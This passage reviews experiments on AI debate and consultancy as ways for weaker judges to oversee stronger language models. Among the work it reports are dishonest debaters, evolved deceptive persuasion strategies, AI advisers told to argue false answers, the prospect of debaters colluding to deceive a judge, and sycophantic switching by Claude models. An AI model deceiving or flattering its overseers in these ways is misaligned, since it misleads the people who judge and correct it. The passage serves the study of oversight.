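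Finally, Barnes and colleagues deliberately looked for puzzles on which debate should work but failed, and for the most devious arguments. Michael and colleagues measured average accuracy over a larger set of questions, and they accept that it may have been high partly because their dishonest debaters missed the best strategies or gave up too easily. Debate could therefore improve a judge's accuracy on most questions and still fail against a dishonest debater who has had time to learn which arguments work.

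## Debate experiments with language models

Khan and colleagues used language models as both debaters, so they could vary the debaters' persuasiveness without changing the rest of the procedure. They ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models available.

### Selecting the most persuasive argument

The questions again came from science fiction stories in QuALITY that the judge could not read. Each question had two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that the dataset's annotators found most tempting. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words per round for three rounds, and a consultant could write up to 300 per round, so the judge read at most 900 words in either format. Debaters were prompted to make their case in the first round, criticise their opponent's in the second and defend their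 own in the third.

A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and marked it for the judge as verified or unverified. Judges had instructions not to trust unverified quotations. Model judges at first gave as much weight to invented quotations as to real ones, until the researchers explained the rule in more detail.

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to make debaters more persuasive. If N is 16, the debater writes 16 versions of its argument for each round. A second model, which has not seen the story, reads each version next to a stock reply in which the opponent merely claims to be right. It estimates how likely a judge is to side with the debater, and the version with the highest estimate goes into the debate. This selection does not require knowing the correct answer. They also tried having a model that had read the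 story criticise the argument so that the debater could rewrite it, but this helped less.

Debaters who had to defend the wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. If they always conceded, the judge would always be right, but we would learn nothing about how judges cope with a debater who keeps defending the wrong answer. The researchers therefore gave both debaters the same instructions and revised them to raise a debater's win rate across both sides, rather than the judge's accuracy.

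### Accuracy of human and model judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges, then kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions without finding out whether they were right.

| Judge accuracy | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
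| Debate | 88% | 76% |

For comparison, a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, and people who had read the stories scored 89% on a broader set of hard QuALITY questions. Human judges of debates did nearly as well as readers, though on somewhat different questions.

Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The difference was clear when they read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and borderline when they could ask questions (*p* = 0.048). The 953 judgments covered only 47 questions, so they were not all independent. But the researchers had already run several smaller experiments on other questions, and judges did better with debate in each one that compared the two formats.

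Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. It also differs from the experience of Michael and colleagues, whose early debates without questions often stopped too soon. Khan's debates had a fixed length, so they could not end early.

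The human judges were, if anything, underconfident. When they read debate transcripts, they made 65% of their judgments with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Pooling several people's judgments on the same question raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so pooling could have corrected the judges' mistakes, the debaters' or both. Model judges were overconfident and favoured longer arguments and answers in certain positions, so the researchers had to limit the length of arguments and show the model judges each debate twice, with the answers swapped.

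### Elo ratings and the truth advantage

Khan and colleagues then held a tournament between 20 debaters, which they made from four language models by varying the amount of selection and criticism. Each debater faced four opponents on 291 questions and argued both sides of every question. From the results, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

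1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

These overall ratings measure persuasiveness. The researchers also gave each debater two further ratings: *C* for arguing the correct answer and *I* for arguing the incorrect one. When the first debater has the correct answer and the second has the incorrect one, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*I*₂ − *C*₁)/400))

Now suppose that a debater faces a copy of itself, so *I*₂ is the same as *I*₁. The judge is right whenever the correct side wins, so the predicted accuracy is

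1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap = *C* − *I*

The gap is the truth advantage, measured in rating points. Accuracy is 50% with a gap of 0, 64% with a gap of 100, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. Barnes and colleagues wanted 90% accuracy, which would require a gap of about 380 points.

In this formula, accuracy depends on the gap between a debater's two ratings, not on how high they are. Adding 200 points to both makes the debater far more persuasive but leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose debater P is rated 100 when arguing for correct answers and 0 when arguing for incorrect ones, while debater R is rated 250 for both. R would win about 76% of debates against P. But a judge would be right 64% of the time in debates between two copies of P and only 50% of the time in debates between two copies of R.

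The formula assumes that the truth advantage is the same on every question. If it were 0 on half the questions and 400 on the rest, accuracy would be about 70%, compared with 76% if it were 200 on every question. Parrish and colleagues found this kind of variation between questions of interpretation and questions of plain fact.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters generally had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. When copies of each debater then faced each other on 400 new questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. The same pattern appeared with three different models as judges. In these debates, a larger advantage for the correct side means higher accuracy by definition, but that advantage did not mathematically have to grow with persuasiveness.

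### Why persuasive consultants lower accuracy

In consultancy, the more often consultants won, the less accurate the judge was. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. As before, let *t* and *f* be how often the judge sides with a consultant defending the true and the false answer. The consultant's average win rate is *w* = (*t* + *f*)/2, and accuracy is

½ + ½(*t* − *f*) = ½ + *t* − *w*

Since *t* cannot be more than 1, accuracy cannot be more than 1.5 − *w*. If consultants win 80% of the time, the judge is right at most 70% of the time, and if they always win, the judge is right half the time. This limit does not apply to debates between copies of one model, because one copy's win is the other's loss, so the average win rate is always 50%. Part of the contrast between the two formats therefore comes from how we measure persuasiveness in each.

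This limit does not explain why selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve. Choosing the best of 16 attempts could then bring out deceptive arguments that the models would rarely produce on the first try. By the formula above, the model judges' 54% accuracy in consultancy means they sided with honest consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with dishonest ones.

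### What made the debaters persuasive

The debaters who won most often were also the most capable models. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and more capable models probably understand the story better as well as argue better. If the most persuasive debaters were simply the best readers, we could learn little from their success about the effect of persuasive skill.

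Best-of-N selection makes a debater more persuasive without changing the model, which helps to separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of the model. When Khan and colleagues applied more selection to the same model, judges became more accurate. The improvement was clearer when the model selecting the arguments was also the judge than when it was a different model. If selection had found arguments that exploited the judge's quirks, accuracy should have suffered most when the same model did both.

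There is less evidence from human judges. The researchers tested two lower-rated debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and people were less accurate with both than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But people were about equally accurate with these two debaters, although their ratings from model judges differed by 139 points. Models and people may therefore be persuaded by slightly different things.

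"Persuasive" in these experiments means only that judges approved. Nobody measured whether the winning arguments told a more complete or plausible story, and there are signs that they won for other reasons. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters made up more of theirs. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. A debater who wins by finding the decisive passage wins more through evidence, like a lawyer who finds a missing witness, than through eloquence.

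To separate the effect of evidence from that of argument, Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants use quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with the usual combination, and least accurate with arguments alone. Quotations helped the side with the correct answer, and adding arguments reduced that advantage. This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found with human readers. If narrative skill means skill at connecting and interpreting evidence, this experiment suggests that it doesn't help judges reach the correct answer, although the tournament results for persuasiveness are favourable.

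The researchers warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater "could simply create an alternative narrative" in which the wrong answer is right. The judge could not detect this, because a well-made false story is as internally consistent as the true one. The researchers expect debate to be useful mainly where debaters can point to something checkable, such as a trusted source or experimental data.

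The judges' mistakes also had more to do with evidence than with eloquence. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments by humans and labelled each with one or more causes. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The correct side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The correct debater did not properly answer the opponent | 26% | – |
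| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The correct answer was only implicit in the story | 14% | 4% |
| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 5% | 3% |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of the dishonest consultant | – | 74% |
| The judge trusted the dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

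In most of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, the story contained a passage that would have proved the correct answer or disproved a false claim, but the honest debater did not use it. Sometimes it repeated an earlier quotation instead. The researchers conclude that the debaters were the main obstacle to higher accuracy, so a better honest debater would probably have helped. It is less certain that improving both debaters would help, because the dishonest one would also argue better.

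### Other tasks, with and without a hidden text

All these results came from one kind of question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images, and the judge had the same information as the debaters. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models as judges.

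Debate was more accurate than consultancy across these tasks. But a judge can also just answer the question alone, and against this baseline debate did less well:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, on text questions with no hidden source |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly more accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
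| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

When a text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all of them did better when they could read the text themselves. On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference. Khan and colleagues also found little benefit from debate without a hidden text. On nine of ten sets of questions, a GPT-4 judge did worse with GPT-4 debaters than when it answered alone or reasoned step by step. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Debate between GPT-4 debaters did not improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2, either.

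A judge without the story has to rely on the debaters, so almost anything true that they quote is useful. A judge who already has a good idea of the answer has less to gain, and the debaters can talk them out of it. The nine-task study suggests another explanation, that developers train models to answer questions and not to judge debates, so some training in judging might help. Khan and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training GPT-3.5 on transcripts of human debates. Its accuracy improved when they trained it on the correct answers but fell when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning.

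*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also repeated the tournament, with five debaters who each gave only an opening argument. All five were more persuasive when they had the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden text, more persuasive debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, and the advantage of having the correct answer seemed to grow slightly. Neither trend was clear on the other text tasks. Choosing the best of four arguments raised the debater's rating but did not significantly raise accuracy. This weakens the best evidence that persuasiveness itself makes judges more accurate, although choosing from four arguments selects less strongly for persuasiveness than choosing from 16, and the two studies selected arguments in different ways.

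Model judges were as accurate after one round of debate as after three in the nine-task study, and they did best after one or two rounds in Khan and colleagues' experiments. A one-round debate in which both debaters write at the same time contains no rebuttal, so it is much like double consultancy. For these models, most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore probably came from showing the judge both sides. Models that had practised rebuttal might make better use of later rounds.

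### The abilities of the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat debate as a game between the judge and the debaters, which the judge wins by choosing the correct answer. They rated models separately as judges and as debaters, and compared both ratings with Chatbot Arena scores, a rough measure of general ability based on users' votes. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but debater ratings were about the same at all levels of ability. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and on a set of logic problems.

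If the truth advantage grew with the debaters' ability, the judge should win more often against stronger debaters, and the debaters' rating should fall. A flat line means the extra ability helped the true side and the false side about equally. This is less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' result, but better than if stronger debaters fooled the judge more often. Engels and colleagues consider it promising, since a good judge may remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

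Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to estimate how well weaker models could supervise stronger ones, sometimes through a chain of models of increasing ability. For a difference of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% with debate. It was between 9% and 14% in three other games, which involved finding a hidden enemy, detecting malicious code and stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the figure for debate is only slightly above chance. They also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

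### When the debater believes the wrong answer

In the debates so far, researchers assigned the wrong answer to a model that could usually tell it was wrong. Future systems may argue for wrong answers that they believe. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* approximates this by selecting the runs in which a speaker's assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. Such a speaker argues alone in what the researchers call open consultancy, and faces an opponent with the other answer in open debate. The model's preferred answer was correct for 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

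Judges in open consultancy tended to agree with the consultant whether or not it was right. Training a model on such judgments would reinforce its mistakes along with its correct answers. Judges in open debate were less accurate than those in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the purpose. Suppose the model is right 88% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it will also be right 88% of the time and will never catch an error. Suppose that with an opponent present, the judge is right 90% of the time when the model is right and 60% of the time when the model is wrong. Overall accuracy is then 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.6, or about 86%. The second judge is slightly less accurate but catches most of the errors, which matters more to someone trying to correct the model. In the actual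 runs with a hidden text, open consultancy did have higher overall accuracy.

Debate's original premise is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a lie is ordinarily something the speaker believes to be false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore tested the effect of belief separately from truth, using moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion, which have no agreed answer. A model counted as believing a position if it chose it in most of five attempts and kept to it when the researchers reworded the question. They discarded the questions on which any model wavered, which left 145 of 300. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

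All four debaters had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. If this holds more widely, part of the truth advantage in earlier experiments may have been a belief advantage. That advantage would help the wrong side whenever a model believed the wrong answer. Open debate would then be a harder test than debate with assigned answers, because the opponent may have to defend the truth without believing it.

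The judge's prior beliefs may also explain the result. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. The researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. Language models learn from similar material, so the judge may often share a debater's belief. The debater would then win more often when arguing for that belief, even if its arguments were no better.

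A comparison of the arguments supports this suspicion. Carro and colleagues showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the arguments against the debater's view, and rated them as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. The researchers suggest that defending something one does not believe may take more elaborate arguments, as it does for human liars. The arguments rated better nevertheless lost more often, so the more persuasive arguments were not the higher-quality ones. But language models judged both persuasiveness and quality, and they have biases of their own.

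Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree with them. The models often abandoned their own view and argued for the judge's supposed view, which they rarely did when they had no description of the judge. Unlike a trial lawyer, who cannot switch clients, a debater who is free to choose an answer can switch sides. Irving and colleagues had hoped that this freedom would make honesty easier, but it could also lead both debaters to tell the judge what they think the judge already believes.

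### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 arguments can only find arguments that a model would already have written occasionally. Training over many debates changes the model and could teach it arguments, honest or deceptive, that it would almost never have produced before. Irving and colleagues also intended debate to be used for training, so training is a more important test.

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported an early attempt to train debaters. According to Khan and colleagues, he used reinforcement learning on QuALITY, with a single turn of debate and no human judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes his results as promising and says that persuasiveness improved accuracy more in his experiments than in the paper's own nine tasks. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates against copies of themselves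 and found that judges became more accurate. Both studies support the idea that rewarding debaters for winning can help judges reach the truth, but both used reading-comprehension questions, where the honest side can support its case with quotations.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared training for persuasion with training for truth. The training changed only the debaters' instructions, not the model. The researchers started with 35 strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One emotional strategy told the model that its father had died the day before, and one deceptive strategy just told it to lie. Copies of a Qwen 2.5 model used the strategies against each other in debates about QuALITY stories. After each of 20 generations, the researchers discarded the worse half of each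 family and had a model write variations on the rest.

In the persuasion condition, a strategy survived by winning debates. In the truth condition, the researchers scored pairs of strategies by how often the judge reached the correct answer after hearing both. Strategies evolved for truth tended to do better on the questions used in training, but strategies evolved for persuasion often did as well or better on new questions. The difference between training and test accuracy was smaller for strategies evolved for persuasion in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions.

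A strategy can have a smaller gap between its training and new-question scores without being more accurate on new questions. For example, one strategy could score 90% in training and another 78%, while both score 75% on new questions. Some training sets in this experiment contained only three or five questions, which makes memorising accidental features of those questions especially likely. With the 32-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the truth condition had a slight advantage.

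In a run with their smallest model, Reedi and colleagues found a strong correlation (*r* = 0.89) between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. This agrees with Khan's result, but they had deliberately kept one family of inept strategies as a control. Strategies that tell a debater to be incoherent will have both low ratings and low accuracy, so they make the correlation look stronger than it might be among competent debaters.

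More troubling, in another run with the smallest model, rational strategies improved fastest at first and led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two. Two generations of a single run are too few to establish a trend. Still, this result would be expected if honest strategies are easier to find and deceptive ones take longer to perfect. If so, a short experiment would make competition look safer than it is. Reedi and colleagues advise against training for persuasion alone because it can reward deception, and propose combining it with training on known answers.

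## AI persuaders and AI judges outside reading-comprehension tests

Most of the favourable results for debate come from questions about a story hidden from the judge, where an honest debater can quote the passage that settles the matter. By contrast, someone who asks an AI system about physics, medicine or the law usually gets answers from that system alone, has nobody to verify its quotations, and already holds opinions, some of them wrong.

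### A single persuasive adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied this situation in four experiments with just over a thousand participants. Each participant first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options and rating their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. Another concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and asked when it would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, not day 5.)

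Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to say false things. It built a track record in the first four conversations, always arguing for the correct answer if it was a helpful adviser and for the wrong answer if it was an unhelpful one. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched. After each conversation, some participants received feedback in the form of the correct answer.

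| Fifth conversation | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant confident and correct | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant confident and correct | 38% | 48% |

In Experiment 3, the adviser argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, regardless of its record. The last row therefore shows how often people gave up a correct answer they had been confident about. The ten-point gap in that row could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35). With feedback, people learned to distrust a bad adviser, though in Experiment 1 most of them still took its advice. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference.

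Jurors resemble the participants without feedback, while the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates resemble those with it.

People trusted the AI before they had seen its record. Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Length may explain some of this gap, because the AI's messages were about four times as long and Parrish and colleagues' readers also favoured longer arguments. But GPT-5 probably knew more about the questions too.

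### When true answers had an advantage

Whether people found true answers more convincing than false ones depended on which questions the researchers picked. In the fifth conversation of the first two experiments, each participant discussed the question they felt least sure of, and true answers were no more convincing than false ones. In Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded 76% of participants when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

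For Experiment 4, the researchers chose questions that participants had answered with high confidence, half correctly and half incorrectly. Every participant disagreed with their adviser in the fifth conversation, so we can calculate their accuracy after that conversation with the earlier formula for consultancy.

| Adviser in Experiment 4 | Success with a true answer | Success with a false answer | Accuracy afterwards |
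|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 63% | about 58% |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 66% |

The AI was more persuasive, but people were more accurate after talking to a human. The truth advantage was significant for human advisers (*p* = 0.001) and fell just short of significance for the AI (*p* = 0.06). But the difference between the two advantages was not significant (*p* = 0.27), so the experiment does not establish that the truth helps AI advisers less than human ones.

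Jones and colleagues then pooled the AI conversations in which the adviser's track record could not have distorted the comparison. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their answer, and 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase came from people who were confident and right. In the fitted model, an AI arguing for a wrong answer persuades 82% of people who are 50% confident in the right answer, but only 60% of those who are 90% confident. Confidence makes less difference among people who start out wrong: an AI arguing for the right answer persuades 83% of those who are 50% confident and 77% of those who are 90% confident.

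The truth advantage therefore seems to depend largely on what the listener already knows. But knowledge did not help people who had no argument to apply it to. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a message that named an answer and gave no reasons. When they disagreed with this hint in the first four rounds without feedback, they followed it 25% of the time if it was true and 32% of the time if it was false. In full conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. A listener who knows something about the subject can check an explanation against that knowledge, and will find more to object to in a false one.

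We also cannot infer from these percentages how often an AI would change someone's mind about an ordinary question, because the researchers wrote questions on which students did no better than chance, and then used each participant's most or least confident answers. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants received no bonus for being right. On the other hand, people tend to consult an AI when they are unsure, and the truth had no advantage when participants were unsure.

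### Why the advantage was larger in earlier studies

AI advisers had a much larger truth advantage with human judges in consultancies about hidden stories. It was 61 points in Michael and colleagues' experiment and, by the consultancy formula, 56 in Khan and colleagues'. These figures are not directly comparable with Jones and colleagues' because the judges started out with almost no opinion, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants had already chosen the opposite answer. The judges could also ask for quotations that software had verified, which put a dishonest consultant without a good quotation at a disadvantage that did not exist in a conversation about physics.

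Newer models may also be better at defending false answers. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up on a false answer. It did so in 54% of the conversations where it had to claim that the sourdough would be half its final size on day 5. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, but the researchers had already removed the questions that caused most of the concessions.

When a human adviser had to argue against an answer that both the adviser and the other person had originally chosen, the adviser succeeded 74% of the time if the new answer was true and 26% if it was false. When the two had disagreed from the start, the figures were 56% and 43%. Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but human advisers in Experiment 4 were about equally persuasive whether they argued for their original answer or against it (50% and 48%).

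The AI advisers' methods were often crude. When they argued for a false answer, 94% of conversations contained a false statement, compared with 7% when they argued for a true one. They very rarely misled people with true statements alone, the tactic that had caused Barnes and colleagues so much trouble. The advisers faced no opponent, and a competent one could have challenged many of their false statements.

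Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, even when the researchers looked only at the AI adviser's first message. The adviser may have flattered people who already seemed receptive, so this does not prove that flattery worked. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not.

Many studies of AI persuasion can't show whether arguing for the truth makes a persuader more convincing. Jones and colleagues report that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found language models at least as good as expert debaters at changing people's political opinions. That result measures persuasion but not accuracy, because there is no agreed correct answer to check those opinions against.

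### Judges who already have strong beliefs

Hearing an opposing debater might protect people whose own beliefs make a false argument sound plausible. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. From a pool of 650 people, they selected as judges 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Judges decided whether a claim was true before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. The debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o and could cite sources that the researchers supplied.

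Mainstream views helped judges only a little with specific claims. Before hearing any arguments, judges with mainstream views were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%. Someone who rightly believes that masks work can still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

| Judge accuracy, before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
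| All judges | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream judges | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate improved accuracy by about the same amount in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges, mainly because consultancy made them worse. Among sceptics, the lead was less than 5 points and not significant (*p* = 0.2). (A figure caption in the paper gives it as significant, but the sample is too small for that.)

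The harm came from consultants who were wrong when the judge was right. They talked mainstream judges out of the correct answer in about 60% of these sessions, and sceptics in 39%. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, the consultant persuaded mainstream judges 78% of the time and sceptics 72%. Across both groups, consultants who disagreed with the judge had a truth advantage of 24 points, somewhat larger than GPT-5's 15 points in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4 but far below the figures for hidden stories.

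In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who felt unsure were as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, unsure judges benefited most from hearing an opponent argue the other side. Judges who started with a confidence of 40% or less were right 77% of the time after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. Of those who started with the right answer, 12% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 41% after a consultancy. Debate's main benefit was to stop people from being misled, since it did not correct significantly more wrong answers than consultancy did.

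Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to only one consultant. After consultancies, they would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

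Debate still left judges wrong about 30% of the claims, while Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong about only 12% of their questions. A scientific paper seldom settles a claim as clearly as a sentence in a story shows what happened in the story, and both debaters can often cite real studies.

We can't attribute the improvement to storytelling. Two language models classified the tactics in the transcripts and agreed that the debaters used conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of the claims. Stories and attempts to build rapport were rare.

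### Language models in place of human judges

Rahman and colleagues also gave the claims to model judges. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time after debates, the same as the human judges. When it was given personas based on the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 77% if the debaters did not know the persona and 78.5% if they did.

If personas made models decide as people do, researchers could use them as cheap substitutes for mock jurors, but the levels of agreement are not encouraging. After debates, models with personas agreed with the corresponding human judge 66% of the time, and models without personas 68%. The human judges were right 70% of the time and the models with personas 78%, so if their mistakes were independent, they would agree about 61% of the time (0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22). The models with personas were therefore only slightly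 better than chance at predicting which claims their human counterparts would get wrong. Personas did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52% to 65%.

A model that is more accurate than people might still make a useful judge in its own right. But if it is to decide legal disputes, we also need to know how far a better advocate can sway it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all chosen because the real judges had disagreed. Each model received a fixed statement of the facts and had to decide a question of law, so it did not have to find facts as a jury does.

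Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The judges were 20 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and chose a winner. Because the advocates appeared on either side at random, each should win half the time if the judge ignores the quality of the argument. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from this result:

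*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of contests each advocate wins out of *n* against the other. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, *p* is 0.25.

All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For the pair with the largest difference, that range was 63% to just over 90%. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least.

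These figures do not show whether skilled advocates made the decisions better or worse, because the cases have no agreed right answer. The cases were also hard enough to divide experienced judges, so a court might want its judge to be open to a good argument. The same advocates might have had much less influence on an easy case.

### Resistance that comes from confusion

Low persuadability is not always a good sign. The least persuadable judge on average was GPT-5-nano, a small model run with minimum reasoning. When Suttle and Lillis repeated trials with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order, GPT-5-nano changed its decision 58% of the time, slightly more often than chance. It seems to have resisted the better advocate only because it could not tell which was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, changed its decision in 11% of the same trials.

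A further test supports this explanation. The judges first decided each case without reading any arguments, then read a single argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano reversed its decision 82% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7% to 11% of the time, depending on how much it could reason. The larger model apparently kept to its own assessment of the case.

The order of the parties affected every judge to some extent, as it does many human mock jurors. Some models favoured the party that came first and others the party that came second, but many of the reversals followed no consistent pattern. Outside law, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that even the best models they tested had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult comparisons between answers to general questions.

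Hearing only one side caused a separate problem for Anthropic's Claude models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read an argument against its earlier decision without seeing that decision, it chose the other side in 11% of trials. When it saw the decision first and the argument came as a user's reply, it switched sides in 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models can acquire in training. Having two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

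### Better points or better presentation

An advocate can win by making a point that the judge would otherwise have missed, or by presenting familiar points more attractively. To find out how much the points themselves mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same model argue against each other, after giving one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Across all eight combinations of two advocate models and four judges, the copy with the summary won between 51% and 68% of the time.

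Only one of the eight results was significant on its own, but all eight favoured the summary, and the chance of that would be 1 in 256 if the summary made no difference. The content of an argument therefore has some influence on model judges. But the effect was small, and Suttle and Lillis say they cannot tell how much of the advocates' success came from content rather than style.

It is also unclear whether the models judged arguments as lawyers do. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates and the models all rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, but only the models put GPT-4o last. The models may have responded to something that the graduates thought unimportant. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, not much more than chance, so their choices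 are not a reliable standard.

Neither Suttle and Lillis nor Rahman and colleagues varied how well the evidence formed a story while keeping the evidence the same. Changing the advocate changes the points as well as the presentation, and swapping the sides leaves each side's argument intact. A direct test would repeat Pennington and Hastie's 1988 experiment with model judges, giving them the same sentences in story order or witness order. If the questions had known answers, researchers could also see whether story order helps the true side more than the false one. The results might not apply to jurors, though, because Pennington and Hastie's students heard each sentence once, while a model can refer back to the whole text as it decides.
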